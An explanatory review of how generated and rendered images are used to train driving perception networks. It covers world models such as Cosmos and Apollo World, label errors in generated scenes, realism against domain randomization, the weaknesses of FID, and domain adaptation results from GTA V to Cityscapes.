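Cosmos is a family of models. The typical uses of the Cosmos 3 generator listed in NVIDIA's *Model Reference* include synthetic data, simulation and policy learning, which in driving means training the part of the software that decides how to steer and brake. The two driving versions from November 2026 were developed from the medium-sized model and trained on about 988,000 multi-camera recordings.

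| Generator | Conditioning input | Meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 | Text, images, video, control video such as depth or edges, sound, actions | General base for data generation, simulation and policy training |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Transfer-Auto | A caption and a scenario map for each camera, optional first frames | Making training data offline |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto | The same, supplied piece by piece | Interactive simulation |
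| Baidu Apollo World | No list of inputs published in Sia's report | Testing robotaxis |

Both driving versions can also produce matching laser scans. The offline version is the natural choice for training data, since nothing has to react while the video is being made. NVIDIA intended an earlier pipeline, *Cosmos-Drive-Dream*, for both perception and policy training.

The streaming version is for testing driving systems. When a system brakes, the next camera image has to show the result, which a fixed video can't do. On one of NVIDIA's large graphics processors, it makes about 33 frames per second for one camera, slightly faster than real time. With seven cameras and 32 processors, it makes about 23 frames per second, short of the 30 it needs. NVIDIA adds that someone still has to check separately whether a driving policy behaves the same way in such a simulation as it would on the road.

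Baidu presented Apollo World on 3 November 2026. Sia (2026), in *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*, reports that the company already uses it to test its Apollo Go robotaxis and that it can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day. It replays difficult situations from real trips and generates others that the cars have not yet encountered. The distance figure is Baidu's own, and it measures the volume of testing, not how useful the images would be for training a perception network.

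### When the picture does not match the request

Unlike a graphics engine, a generative model may not follow the boxes it is given. A requested cyclist may be missing, appear two metres to the left, or be drawn as a pedestrian. The model can also add a parked car that no box describes.

NVIDIA measured how often this happens in 319 generated scenes. An automatic checker compared the video with the boxes in the scenario map and counted matching (TP), missing (FN) and extra (FP) objects. The score is

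F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

| Generator | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 (2025) | 0.741 | 0.137 | 0.151 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Transfer-Auto (2026) | 0.908 | 0.386 | 0.537 |

If missing and extra objects are equally common, an F1 of 0.386 means that the checker found only 39% of the requested pedestrians. The true figure may be higher, because the scenario maps in this test came from a perception network and contained errors, and because the checker can miss small, distant pedestrians. But human raters also gave pedestrians only 1.64 out of 3, against 2.43 for lanes, so the checker does not fully explain the low score. The newer model is much better than its predecessor. Its cars are probably good enough to label from the boxes in most cases, but its pedestrians are not.

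Both false and missing labels harm training. A box where the image shows no pedestrian trains the network to report something it can't see, as does a graphics engine's label on a hidden car. If a visible pedestrian has no box, training penalises the network for detecting her.

### Reusing the conditioning input as the label

The simplest way to label a generated image is to reuse the boxes given to the generator as input, trusting that it drew the objects where the boxes placed them. This requires no extra labelling, and the labels become more accurate as generators follow their input more closely. Researchers often do this for an entire real dataset, generating a new version of each recorded scene from its boxes and map and keeping the original labels.

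Denser controls reduce the errors. Zeng and colleagues insert a truck whose box is exact because a program rendered the truck at a known position. The generator also receives the truck's picture and outline, so it is much less likely to move the truck elsewhere.

Noguchi applies the same idea to real photographs. The program extracts classes, depth and edges from a photograph, then uses all three to generate a new image with different weather or light, so the photograph's labels should still fit. Class images alone are not enough for this, since they show where the road is but may not show its lane markings. Noguchi cites an earlier system, SynDiff-AD, whose makers reported missing lane markings and distorted vehicles. On 3,048 photographs from Waymo's public dataset, Noguchi's model preserved depth, edges and objects better than DGInStyle, a generator guided by class images. DGInStyle preserved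 the classes more accurately, so which method gives better labels depends on what the labels describe.

### Labelling afterwards with another network

A developer can also label the generated image itself instead of using the request as the label. NVIDIA (2026) includes an automatic labelling tool in Cosmos Data Factory, a collection of programs for building datasets. This method works for any image, even one made from a text prompt without boxes. If the generator fails to draw a requested pedestrian, the labels will contain a box there only if the labelling network detects one by mistake.

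Using an existing perception network to label generated images is circular. A developer generates images of night rain because perception networks do badly in it, so the labelling network will tend to miss the people whom the new network most needs to learn about, and the new network then learns to miss them too. A much larger labelling network reduces the problem. It can be too slow to run in a car, because it can label the images overnight. Distances remain difficult to label, because a single camera image does not directly show how far away something is.

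A program can combine the two remedies by comparing the requested boxes with those a detector finds and discarding images where they disagree. This removes many false labels, but it also discards images with correctly drawn objects that the detector missed, so the remaining images are easier than the original set.

### Finding the drawn object and refitting its box

A third remedy uses the request to find the object, and the picture to correct its box. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to insert objects into scenes from nuScenes. An AI agent based on a GPT-6 model looks at a scene in which a detector does badly and decides what to add, how many and on which side. The insertion then has three steps.

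1. **Pick.** A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, proposes a point in the front camera's image. It sees the road area and the space that other objects already occupy. A geometry program combines the point with the camera's calibration, the road surface and the typical size of such an object to get a first 3D box. The projected box marks the region to edit.
2. **Draw.** An image-editing model paints the object into that region. The object may come out smaller than planned or slightly to one side.
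3. **Refit.** A second vision-language model looks at a crop of the edited image and draws a tight 2D box around the object as it actually appears. The geometry program then adjusts the 3D box until its projection fits the 2D one, within limits set by the scene and the class.

The program also checks that the box is geometrically valid and that the pixels inside it have changed. If an insertion fails, the agent receives the reason and can try again. In the first round, the agent retried 431 of 520 failed insertions, and in 329 of those retries it kept the same kind of object but moved it to the other side. A six-camera generator then turns the edited first frame into a video. These videos improved a detector.

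Refitting corrects the position in the image better than the distance. A person 1.75 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall in the image as a person 1.93 metres tall at 22 metres. The program can estimate the distance from the point where the feet touch the road, but the estimate is less exact further away. With the camera from the pedestrian example, an error of one pixel at the feet changes the estimated distance by 0.2 metres at 20 metres and by 1.3 metres at 50 metres. The error at 50 metres is well over the strictest nuScenes limit of 0.5 metres.

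Yao and colleagues also tested the system without feedback. The agent wrote the whole editing plan at once, and the tools carried it out. Of 1,248 attempted insertions, 117 changed nothing in the target region, yet the system accepted them and kept their boxes. In one scene, the training data contained a box for a pedestrian who was not in the image.

That is 117 / 1,248, or 9.4% of all attempts. The share among the labels that reached the training data is at least as high, because rejected attempts add no labels. Yao and colleagues do not give the number of accepted insertions. If two thirds had passed, 832 labels would remain and 14% of them would be false. Two thirds is close to the success rate of their interactive agent in later rounds when it had no memory of earlier ones. These figures cover only boxes with nothing new inside, and counting misplaced boxes and badly drawn objects would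 raise them. The share of false labels across all objects in the scenes would be lower, because the recorded objects keep their original labels.

Comparing the pixels before and after an edit would catch all 117 cases, and the interactive version does this. However, the refit takes place in the first frame, and the generator then continues the scene from a sequence of boxes and maps. Labels later in the video can still be wrong, for example if the inserted pedestrian fades or drifts away from her box after two seconds.

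## How realistic must a training image be?

Hammam and colleagues doubted whether synthetic images are completely photorealistic. Photorealism can mean three things. An image may look real to a person. It may be close to real photographs in a feature space, where a pretrained network represents each image as a list of numbers and similar images get similar lists. Or it may be useful, so that a network trained on it does better on real roads. Developers need usefulness, but they often use the other two as substitutes because they can check them without training a perception network.

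### Convincing, close and useful images

Human ratings of realism and image-quality metrics do not always predict segmentation performance. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) compares all three on Earth-observation images. People rated one dataset as more realistic than another (3.42 against 3.09 out of 5), yet segmentation networks scored 58.3 with the first and 66.2 with the second. Adding GAN images to a real training set raised the set's FID, the usual measure of distance from real images, from 2.1 to 21.3, but the segmentation score still rose slightly, from 76.5 to 77.6.

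Programs that rate image quality can score renders higher than photographs. In *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2025) ran one such program, NIMA, on photographs from KITTI and on two rendered copies of the same streets. The photographs scored 3.73 and both copies scored 4.56. Renders are sharp and clean, which raises their quality score but makes them less like the images from a car's camera.

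An image's usefulness also depends on the other images in the training set. In *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, Benkedadra, Saoudi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for construction sites on sets of 3,000 images. Its mAP was 55.0 with real photographs alone, 38.5 with diffusion images alone and 4.5 with renders from the Unity game engine alone. But when they replaced 10% of the photographs, the score rose to 62.7 with renders and 57.9 with diffusion images. The renders may have helped more because they showed new arrangements of workers and machines, while the diffusion images were new versions of the same photographs. The result needs repeating, because the score fell to 40.8 with 25% renders and the researchers do not report how much the score varies between runs.

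### The case for variety

Domain randomization varies colours, textures, light and layout in rendered images so widely that real images look like one more variation to the model. If a car is striped in one image and covered in leaves in the next, the model can't use the car's surface to find it and must learn to use features that stay the same, such as its shape.

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for a robot that picks up objects from a table. A network learned to locate simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, from crudely rendered images in which each surface had a random flat colour, gradient or checkerboard. Its average error on 480 real webcam pictures was about 1.5 centimetres. Accuracy fell markedly when the team used fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving other objects out of the training images raised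 the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, so variety helped only where it covered what the real pictures contained.

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) placed 36 car models at random in front of unrelated photographs, covered the cars with other photographs, and added floating cones and spheres. They trained three detectors separately on these images and on Virtual KITTI, then tested them on 500 KITTI photographs. The random images gave better average precision for two detectors (71.5 against 64.6, and 46.3 against 36.1), but slightly worse for the most accurate one (78.1 against 79.7).

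The comparison favoured randomization because the team used 100,000 randomized images but only 2,500 from Virtual KITTI, and counted only large cars almost wholly inside the picture. The team also stopped training when the score on the test photographs levelled off, which inflates all the results. A separate test of the method's parts is more informative. The score was 73.7 with everything randomized, 67.6 with fixed lighting and 69.0 without random textures.

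This method was weak on small and partly hidden cars. These cars cover few pixels, so a detector needs the surrounding street to recognise them, but randomly placed cars have no street around them. *Structured Domain Randomization* (Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues, 2018) therefore keeps the layout plausible. Its program picks one of about 20 road types, then puts vehicles in lanes, pedestrians on sidewalks and houses beside the road. Colours, light, road shape and the number of cars remain random. The table gives average precision for cars in about 7,500 KITTI photographs, with a required overlap of 0.7 between the predicted and labelled boxes.

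| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Virtual KITTI | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Grand Theft Auto V | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Structured randomization | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Using more images did not make up for the lack of street context. On the hard cases, training on 100,000 plainly randomized images gave a score of 25.6, while training on 1,000 structured images gave 43.7. When Prakash and colleagues removed components of their method one at a time, they found that random colour saturation mattered most and that street context was also important.

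The detector scored 45.6 on hard cases in a subset of KITTI when trained on 70,000 real photographs from BDD100K, against 52.5 when trained on the structured renders. The BDD100K photographs were realistic, but they came from different streets and cameras than KITTI's. Training on 6,000 photographs from KITTI gave a score of 88.8.

### The case for faithful light and materials

In *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?*, Movshovitz-Attias, Kanade and Sheikh (2016) varied the rendering quality of training images for a network that estimates which way a car faces. They rendered cars with simple materials under uniform light, with realistic materials under uniform light, and with realistic materials under a lamp of random position, colour and strength. They then added each kind of image to a set of real photographs.

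Better materials reduced the error, and adding the lamp reduced it further. With the simplest renders, the error rose once they outnumbered the photographs, but this did not happen with the better renders. The improvement from materials is good evidence that realism helps, because little else changed. The improvement from the lamp is ambiguous, because a lamp that moves and changes colour adds variety as well as realistic shading.

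Wrenninge and Unger argued the same for whole street scenes, using their path-traced Synscapes images. They trained one segmentation network on each of three rendered datasets and tested it on Cityscapes. Synscapes gave an mIoU of 50.4, the Grand Theft Auto images 32.2 and SYNTHIA 32.7. Wrenninge and Unger call this strong evidence that realism matters.

The comparison is weaker evidence for realistic rendering than it appears, because the datasets differ in other ways too. Synscapes imitates the content of Cityscapes and has a new scene in every image. SYNTHIA lacks some of the classes, and its network scored zero on open ground, trucks and trains. The missing classes explain little of the gap, since the averages over the other 16 classes are about 55 for Synscapes and 39 for SYNTHIA. Further training on real images from Cityscapes reduced Synscapes' advantage much more. The three networks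 then scored 78.9, 77.6 and 77.5, against 76.6 for one trained on Cityscapes alone.

*RealDriveSim* (2025) introduces a dataset of the same name and reports similar differences for object detection. Detectors trained only on rendered images reached an mAP on Cityscapes of 48.6 with RealDriveSim, 44.1 with Synscapes, 14.9 with SHIFT and 9.9 with VIPER, another dataset from Grand Theft Auto V. The datasets again differ in content, and the detectors trained on SHIFT and VIPER found no riders or trains, which lowers their averages. But there is a large gap even for cars, where the detector trained on SHIFT scored 44.2 and the one trained on Synscapes scored 74.3.

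The arguments for realism and for randomization conflict less than they seem to, because both experiments used some of each. Prakash and colleagues copied the layout of real streets and randomized the surfaces, while Wrenninge and Unger simulated light faithfully and varied every scene. Neither experiment shows what realistic surfaces add when the scenes stay the same.

### Tests with the same content

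Newer tests come closer to isolating appearance. *NeuralSRender* (2026) describes a generative model that repaints video from the CARLA simulator. Perception networks were trained on either the original renders or repainted versions of the same scenes, then tested on real images without further training. The repainted versions differ in what the generative model received from the engine. Detection scores are average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

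| Training images | Detection | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA renders | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Repainted from depth only | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| Repainted from edges only | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| Repainted from surface colour only | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| Repainted with the full method | 40.6 | 40.8 |

A more realistic appearance improved detection by 5.5 points and segmentation by 8.4. Compared with the plain renders, the depth-only version improved segmentation but worsened detection. Depth constrains the large surfaces but leaves the generative model freer to alter small objects, so some boxes may no longer have fitted. If so, making images more realistic at the loss of label accuracy would help with roads and buildings but harm the detection of cars.

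Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, kept the layout fixed in another way. They generated 18 sets of 10,000 images from the same 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes and trained a new detector on each set. The sets differed in how long the generator had trained, how many steps it took and how strong its guidance was. Guidance made the largest difference. Detectors reached an mAP between 17.6 and 19.9 with the weakest guidance and between 11.0 and 12.4 with the strongest, compared with 24.6 when trained on the original photographs.

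Appearance alone can nearly halve a detector's score, but the experiment does not separate the effects of realism and variety, because strong guidance tends to make images both less natural and more alike.

Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026), in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, tested rendering choices individually for detectors of industrial parts. Placing objects by simulated physics, drawing light strength from an exponential distribution, using coloured light and randomizing materials all helped consistently. Their results suggest that how developers create variety can matter more than how many images they use. Developers can also pursue realism and variety together, since physical placement adds realism and random materials add variety.

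Some driving software may need hardly any realism. *RAP* (2025) trains planners, which decide where the car should go, on scenes drawn as plain boxes and lane lines. A further training step brings the planner's internal features for these drawings close to those for photographs. The paper argues that driving decisions depend on geometry and movement, not texture. This argument doesn't apply to a perception network, which has to find the cars in a photograph.

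### Traces that people overlook

Training strengthens a network's reliance on any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label, whether or not the pattern belongs to the object. Suppose a program paints pedestrians into photographs and leaves their outlines slightly sharper than everything else, a difference a person would hardly notice. A network can lower its error by detecting sharp outlines. It will then do well on more images from the same program but miss real pedestrians, whose outlines are no sharper than their surroundings.

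Such a trace does the most harm when it appears only on the objects. Noise or blur over the whole image does not reveal where a pedestrian is, although it can still change how the network responds.

Wrenninge and Unger suspect that visible polygon edges in the Grand Theft Auto and SYNTHIA images lead networks to confuse classes, but they did not test this separately. They did measure the effect of motion blur by testing a Cityscapes-trained network on their own images. The two scene settings that affected accuracy most were the height of the sun and the speed of the camera car, which determines the blur. Blur reduced accuracy most for poles, walls and fences, though people can still recognise them easily.

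Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues saved all their renders as JPEGs because most photographs are JPEGs, and because earlier work had found that compression can affect a classifier even when it is too weak to notice.

Yao and colleagues examined a network trained on ordinary photographs. Its early layers grouped images by dataset, separating KITTI from the two rendered copies, while its later layers grouped them by scene. The early layers therefore respond to differences in surface appearance even when the streets are the same. A detector could learn to rely on these differences during training, though this result does not prove that they harm its performance.

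Randomization addresses this problem by varying textures so that surface marks are useless as clues. Realistic simulation instead models the lens, sensor and compression so that rendered images have the same marks as real ones.

### What FID measures

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images without training a perception network. An existing image classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of 2,048 features. A program then computes the mean μ of the features in each set and their covariance Σ, which describes how they spread and vary together. With r for real and g for generated images,

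FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2}).

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Lower values mean that the sets are more alike.

With a single feature, the covariances are just squared standard deviations. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in the generated ones. Then

FID = (0 − 1)² + 1 + 4 − 2 × √(1 × 4) = 2.

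Half of this comes from the shifted mean and half from the wider spread.

FID does not take labels into account. If someone shuffled all the bounding boxes among the images of a training set, the set would become useless for training, but its FID would stay the same.

Rare cases hardly affect FID either. Suppose 1% of the real images show fog, and the fog moves the feature from a mean of 0 to a mean of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A generated set that matches the clear images perfectly but contains no fog has an FID of about 0.003. This score is almost perfect, even if the developer wanted synthetic images specifically for the fog.

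Nam and colleagues found a similar weakness in FID with real drone footage. They compared a reference set with a narrow selection from the same footage, limited to one main class, sequence or range of sizes, and with a varied selection from elsewhere. The narrow selection was closer to the reference set by FID. The researchers consider this the wrong ranking for choosing training data, though that is a judgement about the sets and not a measured detector score.

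FID is also imprecise for small sets. Patricio, Dehban and Ventura (2025), in *FLORA*, approximate the variance of an FID estimate as A/n_r + B/n_g, where n_r and n_g are the numbers of real and generated images and A and B are constants. Their generator had the best FID on five of six datasets and also gave the best detection on five of six. These results are only weak evidence that FID predicts detection, because the methods compared also differ in how well their labels fit the images.

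### The six-dataset study

Félix, Dehban and Ventura later tested the link more directly in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (November 2026). They began with 200 labelled photographs from each of six datasets. A diffusion model repainted selected objects in these photographs, and the new images kept the original bounding boxes. The team added 50, 100 or 200 of the new images and trained a detector three times for each amount. They chose the best amount using validation images, then measured mAP on separate test images.

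| Dataset | Photographs only | With generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium | 35.9 | 35.5 | −0.4 |
| Cotton | 8.1 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| MRI | 21.4 | 31.6 | +10.2 |
| Road Traffic | 44.8 | 42.0 | −2.8 |
| Robotmaster | 18.6 | 21.6 | +3.1 |
| Underwater | 6.0 | 11.3 | +5.3 |

Road Traffic, the dataset closest to driving, started with the best score and lost the most. All three amounts of generated images had already lowered its validation score. The large gains came on datasets where the detector started out weak, which fits the researchers' suggestion that generated images help more in unusual fields that pretraining covers less well.

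For each dataset and amount, the team correlated the image metrics with the change in validation mAP. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 none. Lower FID is supposed to be better, so a useful FID would correlate negatively with the change in mAP, but the correlation was 0.12. KID, a related distance, also had the wrong sign, at 0.21 or 0.32 depending on the reference images. Recall, which measures how much of the real images' variety the generated ones cover, should have correlated positively but came out at −0.41. There were only 18 values, and they overlapped because the larger sets included the smaller ones, so these figures show only that the scores did not reliably predict the change in mAP here, not that better scores do harm.

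Filtering did not consistently help either. The program rejected edits that spilled outside their region, left a visible seam or changed too few pixels, and it favoured a balanced selection. This raised the mean mAP in 7 of 18 comparisons and lowered it in 11. For Robotmaster, too few images passed, so the program filled 95 of 350 places with unfiltered ones.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Pose Data Help?*, also saw no benefit from filtering when training networks to locate people's joints. A network trained on real photographs plus unfiltered synthetic images scored 76.1, and one trained on photographs plus filtered images scored 75.3. They trained each network only once and generated the two synthetic sets separately, so the difference is too small to count against filtering in general.

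Nam and colleagues had better results with FID. In their test with fixed layouts, it ranked the training sets in almost the same order as detector accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.91 on everyday photographs and 0.89 on drone images. Their sets were large, differed widely in quality and did not mix real and generated images, whereas Félix and colleagues added at most 200 images from one generator to 200 photographs. FID can probably sort good generators from bad ones when the content is the same, but it is a poor guide to how many images to add or which ones to keep.

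### Other ways to predict training value

Nam and colleagues propose a measure that takes content into account. It sorts images into groups by the number and size of their objects, and in one version also by class. It compares real and synthetic images within each group, then adds a penalty if the groups have different shares in the two sets:

score = distance within groups + overall distance × difference in shares.

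The best versions reached rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.96, but a different version was best on each dataset. Grouping by class reduced the correlation for FID from 0.91 to 0.01 on the everyday photographs because the groups became too small. A developer without detector scores could not be certain which version to trust. The measure also uses the boxes without checking them, so it would not show that a pedestrian was missing from one.

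Yao and colleagues measure style instead. They record which responses in a network's early layer tend to occur together, regardless of where in the image. A second network, trained to group real datasets and keep rendered ones apart, condenses this record into 64 numbers. The distance from the real average was 0.10 for KITTI and 0.14 for nuScenes, which are real, and 0.21 for SHIFT and 0.32 for Virtual KITTI, which are rendered. The method can show whether a change in the renderer brings the images closer to photographs. However, Yao and colleagues did not test whether a shorter distance means a better detector, and two versions of their score rank two repainted CARLA sets in opposite order of closeness to reality.

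In cross-testing, a developer takes a network trained on real photographs, runs it on synthetic images and scores its output against their labels. A low score means that the images or labels differ from those the network was trained on. Wrenninge and Unger's network, trained on Cityscapes, scored 63.6 on Synscapes, 45.8 on the Grand Theft Auto images and 23.9 on SYNTHIA. Synscapes was also the best of the three for training, but the other two were almost as good as each other, despite the 22-point gap in their cross-test scores. A synthetic set of easy, typical streets could also score well but be of little use for training.

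Training on the candidate images and testing on real ones is the only direct measure. It covers appearance, content and labels together, provided the test photographs include the conditions that matter. This took Nam and colleagues 1.3 hours per set with a fairly small detector on one large graphics processor, while their own measure took 12.7 minutes. A developer with twenty sets can use the faster measure to discard the worst, then train on the rest. One training run per set may not be enough, though, because scores can vary widely between runs. In the six-dataset study, the Robotmaster score with photographs alone had a standard deviation of 16.6 points over three runs, more than five times the gain from the generated images.

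## Do networks trained on rendered images work on real ones?

When a network trained on rendered images is used on real ones, the rendered images are its source domain and the real ones are its target domain. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on the errors a network can make in the target domain. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Rein++* that this analysis inspired many methods for adapting a network to a new domain.

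### A limit on the error

The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a pixel shows road. If S is the source, T the target and ε the share of wrong decisions, every network h satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The term ε_S(h) is the network's error on new rendered images. It is usually small, because a graphics engine supplies plenty of labelled images.

The divergence d(S, T) compares how often two networks of the same design disagree on rendered images and on real ones. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates that any such pair can produce. For example, one network might rely on the texture of the asphalt and the other on the position of the curbs. If they therefore disagree on 2% of pixels in rendered streets but on 30% in real ones, d is at least 2 × (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.56.

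The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors on rendered and real images that a single network of this design could reach. It is large when the two sets of labels follow different rules. For example, if the rendered labels treat a fence as one solid area but human annotators mark only its bars, no network can label the gaps correctly under both rules.

The proof compares h with the best joint network, h*. On real images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on real images than on rendered ones, and on rendered images they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

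With a source error of 3% and a λ of 4%, the example gives an upper limit on real error of at least 35%, though the network might get only 8% of real pixels wrong. For large networks, the limit is often useless as a number. These networks can learn to recognise traces of the renderer, so some pair of them will agree on nearly all renders and disagree on nearly all photographs, which pushes the limit towards 100%. Computing λ also requires labels for real images, and the theorem applies to error rates, not mIoU.

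The bound is still a useful guide to what can go wrong. Making rendered and real images, or a network's features for them, more alike reduces the divergence. But if a method aligns features without regard to class, it may match rendered trees with real buildings. No classifier can then separate trees from buildings correctly in both domains, so λ rises.

### From a video game to German streets

In a popular test of transfer, researchers train a segmentation network on Richter and colleagues' images from Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V) and score it on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. They have used this test for years with the same rendered images, so the results show how much methods have improved.

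Plain training on the game images used to work badly. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) reports an mIoU of 37.1 for a network design from 2017. The network scored 82.5 on vegetation but only 44.1 on cars, 0.1 on trains and 53.8 on road, which is too low for safe driving.

The table combines results from Englert and Dubbelman (2025), *VFM-UDA++*, Wei and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026). Every network except the one in the last row had labels only from GTA V. Some also trained on Cityscapes photographs without their labels.

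| Method | Year | Unlabelled Cityscapes photographs | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, older network | 2017 | No | 37.1 |
| ADVENT | 2019 | Yes | 45.5 |
| DAFormer | 2022 | Yes | 68.3 |
| HRDA | 2022 | Yes | 73.8 |
| MIC | 2023 | Yes | 75.9 |
| Rein | 2024 | No | 66.4 |
| Plain training, VFM-UDA++ network | 2025 | No | 71.8 |
| VFM-UDA++ | 2025 | Yes | 79.8 |
| Rein++ | 2025 | No | 71.9 |
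| Rein++ with adaptation | 2025 | Yes | 78.2 |
| SIFR | 2026 | No | 71.3 |
| MIC with added guidance | 2026 | Yes | 77.4 |
| VFM-UDA++ network, Cityscapes labels | 2025 | Not needed | 85.0 |

Two changes account for most of the progress: self-training on unlabelled photographs, and backbones pretrained on huge image collections. (A backbone is the large part of a network that turns an image into features. A smaller part, the head, turns the features into classes.)

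### How self-training works

Early adaptation methods such as ADVENT tried directly to make a network's outputs for rendered and real images alike. They trained a second network to tell from an output whether the image was rendered or real, and trained the first network to prevent this. Self-training instead trains the network on real photographs, with labels predicted by a network.

*What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) describes the simplest version. A network trained on rendered images predicts labels for the photographs, called pseudo-labels, and a new network trains on both sets of images. The new network also learns the old one's mistakes, so the gain is small. In the paper's test, the score rose from 71.8 to 73.6.

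DAFormer, HRDA and MIC keep improving the pseudo-labels during training. A teacher network labels the photographs for a student network, and after every step the program moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's:

teacher = α × teacher + (1 − α) × student.

*Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* sets α to 0.99. This makes the teacher's weights roughly an average of the student's over the last hundred steps, so a single bad step has little effect on the teacher.

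The program also limits the influence of uncertain guesses. It computes q, the share of pixels for which the teacher gives its top class a probability above 0.968, and uses

total error = error on the rendered image + q × error on the photograph.

If the teacher is that sure about 60% of the pixels, the photograph's error counts for 0.6 of its full value.

The student has a harder task than the teacher. The program cuts some objects out of a rendered image and pastes them, with their exact labels, into the photograph. MIC also blanks out 70% of the photograph's patches, while the teacher is given the whole picture. The student must therefore infer what a missing patch shows from its surroundings. A strip between road and houses, for example, is probably sidewalk, whatever its texture. With refinements of this kind, self-training raised the score of Englert and colleagues' network from 71.8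 to 79.8, compared with 73.6 without them.

The network's design matters as much as the training method. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reruns DAFormer's and MIC's training methods on two networks. DAFormer's method scored 57.6 and MIC's scored 63.5 on an older convolutional network, compared with 66.7 and 75.2 on the newer transformer that DAFormer introduced. Much of the jump in the table between 2019 and 2022 therefore comes from a better network.

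The improvement was greatest for rare objects such as trains, on which ADVENT scored 1.7, DAFormer 65.1 and MIC 80.4. DAFormer trains its student network more often on images that contain rare classes, which may explain part of the improvement.

Confidence thresholds favour pixels that are already easy to classify. The 2026 method counters this with SAM, a pretrained model that divides a picture into regions without naming them. If all the confident pixels in a region have the same class, the whole region gets that class, including the uncertain pixels at its edges. A second addition pulls the student's features towards the average features of each class in DINOv3, another large pretrained model. The two additions together raised MIC's score from 75.2 to 77.4, but the network still reached only 52.1 on open ground and 55.2 on riders.

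### What large pretrained backbones add

Wei and colleagues froze large backbones pretrained on general image collections and trained only a new head on the game images. With DINOv2, this scored 68.1 on Cityscapes, higher than most earlier methods trained without Cityscapes photographs. Size alone did not decide the result, since InternVL, a larger model with 6 billion parameters, scored 63.9. CLIP scored 54.8.

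Freezing the backbone protects what it has learned. If training can change all its weights, 25,000 game images may replace features that work on many kinds of photograph with features that work only in the game. Freezing also makes the divergence smaller, even though the images stay the same. The divergence in the bound depends on the pair of networks whose behaviour differs most between the domains, and there are fewer pairs to choose from if only the head can vary.

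A completely frozen backbone can't adjust to streets, however. Rein, the first version of Wei and colleagues' method, therefore adds small trained corrections between its layers. Each layer produces a list of c features for every patch of the image. Rein compares these features f with a small set of trained lists T, called tokens:

S = softmax(f · Tᵀ / √c).

The softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. Rein mixes the tokens according to these weights, passes the result through small trained layers to get a correction Δf, and sends f + Δf to the next layer. Patches on a car and patches on the road can thus get different corrections. This trains under 1% as many parameters as the backbone contains. (Rein's 66.4 in the table is lower than the 68.1 for plain freezing partly because Wei and colleagues later tested at a higher resolution.)

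The backbone can also be protected by training it slowly instead of freezing it. Englert and colleagues trained all of DINOv2's weights but updated the backbone ten times more slowly than the head, and its early layers more slowly still. This plain training on GTA V scored 71.8, nearly twice the 2017 network's 37.1. Newer methods that use no real street images have hardly improved on that score, which suggests that the game images now limit it.

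In these results, "synthetic only" describes the labels. The backbones were pretrained on a vast number of real photographs, and learned how real surfaces look from those rather than from the game. Englert and Dubbelman compared networks of similar size with different pretraining, all adapted using labelled rendered images and unlabelled photographs. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet, an older labelled collection of about a million photographs, scored 72.5 on Cityscapes, and DINOv2 scored 79.1. On WildDash2, a varied set of difficult real scenes that none of the networks had trained on, the scores were 58.6 and 68.0.

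### The remaining gap

Studies by Englert and Dubbelman and by Englert and colleagues tested the same large DINOv2 network with many combinations of labels and photographs. The real training sets in the table include Mapillary Vistas, a large and varied collection of street photographs.

| Labels from | Unlabelled photographs from | Cityscapes | WildDash2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA V | None | 71.8 | 65.5 |
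| GTA V | Cityscapes | 79.8 | 69.0 |
| GTA V, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | None | 79.7 | 67.3 |
| GTA V, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | Cityscapes | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| GTA V, SYNTHIA, Synscapes | Five real datasets | 82.2 | 71.3 |
| BDD100K (real) | None | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas, ACDC (real) | None | 83.0 | 73.9 |
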